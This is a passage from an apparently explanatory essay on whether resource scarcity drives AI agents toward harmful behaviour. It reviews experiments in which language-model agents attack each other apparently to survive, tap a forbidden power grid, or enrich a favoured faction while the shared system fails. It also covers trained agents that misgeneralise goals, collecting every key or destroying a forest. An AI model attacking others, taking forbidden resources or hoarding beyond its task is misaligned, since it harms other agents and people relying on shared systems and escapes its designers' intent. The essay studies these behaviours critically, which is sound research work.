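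*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* varied the supply more systematically, testing seven agents with capacities from one to six. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, groups that learned from experience and combined different models overloaded the system more than the simplest groups did. Above that point, they almost never overloaded it. When agents could also form factions and capacity was one, the system failed in over 90% of rounds, while agents in the favoured faction won 84% of the time.

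These were tiny models that only predicted the next number in a sequence, and separate software turned each prediction into a choice. The researchers had also set the simplest agents to make requests at a rate that matched the capacity, which gave those agents a built-in advantage when supplies were short. The study is better evidence about learning in groups than about intelligence, but it shows that individual agents can benefit greatly from a shortage that harms the group, so they may have no reason to end it.

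### How much depends on the prompt

A sentence in the prompt can affect an agent's behaviour more than the supply of food does. In the test with two agents and no food, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often. They suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a real survival instinct, because the attacks became rarer once the model was told it was playing a game. The drop can be explained at least as well by the model inferring from the prompt what sort of story it is in.

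The drop may also be smaller than it looks. The study's percentages for this test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Small changes elsewhere in the prompt, such as replacing "kill" with "eliminate", made little difference.

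DECIDE-SIM provides stronger evidence. Raising the supply from its lowest level to its highest reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps on the forbidden grid from 36.0 to 24.7 per run. At the lowest supply, telling the model that it feels guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after sharing power reduced its taps to 8.5. The same instructions reduced Qwen 2.5 72B's taps by less, from 31.3 to 20.8.

Mohammadi and Yavari had more success with Qwen when they delivered the message about guilt only after an agent had tapped the grid, which cut its taps to 6.9. Agents that knew about the guilt beforehand sometimes planned to tap the grid first and make up for it later by giving away power.

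In The Energy Society, too, the stated goal influenced behaviour more than the supply did. One of the small models never donated energy when its goal was to maximise its own, but donated on 29% of its turns when its goal was to maximise the group's. It still donated on 24% of its turns after the researchers halved the number of questions.

An agent with a firm final goal, like those in Omohundro's and Cohen's arguments, should not change its behaviour this much because of a sentence or two. The language models in these experiments largely took their goals from the prompt, so the results are better evidence of how models interpret instructions under scarcity than of what a more independent agent would want. The experiments also used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models don't simply continue the trend. GPT-4o attacked in most of its trials without food, but its successor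 GPT-4.1 never did.

### Goals learned under scarcity or plenty

The supply of resources can affect an agent's goals as well as its choices if the agent is still in training. For example, the agent mentioned earlier, from a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. Thorstad notes that it ignored the chests where keys were plentiful.

When keys are scarce, an agent that aims to open chests can behave just like one that aims to collect keys. Suppose a maze has five keys and ten chests. Both agents will try to collect every key. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the first agent needs only three keys, but the second will try to collect all ten. Designers who had only watched their agent in the five-key maze couldn't tell whether its demand for keys had a limit.

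In 2022, Shah and colleagues described an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, chopping as fast as possible. In new surroundings, it destroyed the forest. While trees were plentiful, it could have earned the same reward as an agent that would slow down to save the last few, so its reward might not have revealed the problem.

Both cases bear on Cohen's contrast between finite and infinite resources. An agent trained where computing power and money are always short might learn to gather them because they help with its tasks, or might come to value them for their own sake. Its behaviour would look the same either way until it had more than its tasks required, so observing it only under scarcity would not be enough to predict what it would do with a surplus.

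Thorstad replies that an agent's goals become less likely to go wrong in this way as it trains in more varied surroundings. He points out that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and leave the chests shut. Variety should help, and designers could include mazes with too many keys and forests with too few trees. A real surplus of energy, money or computing power is harder to include, because companies that train AI systems are short of all three.
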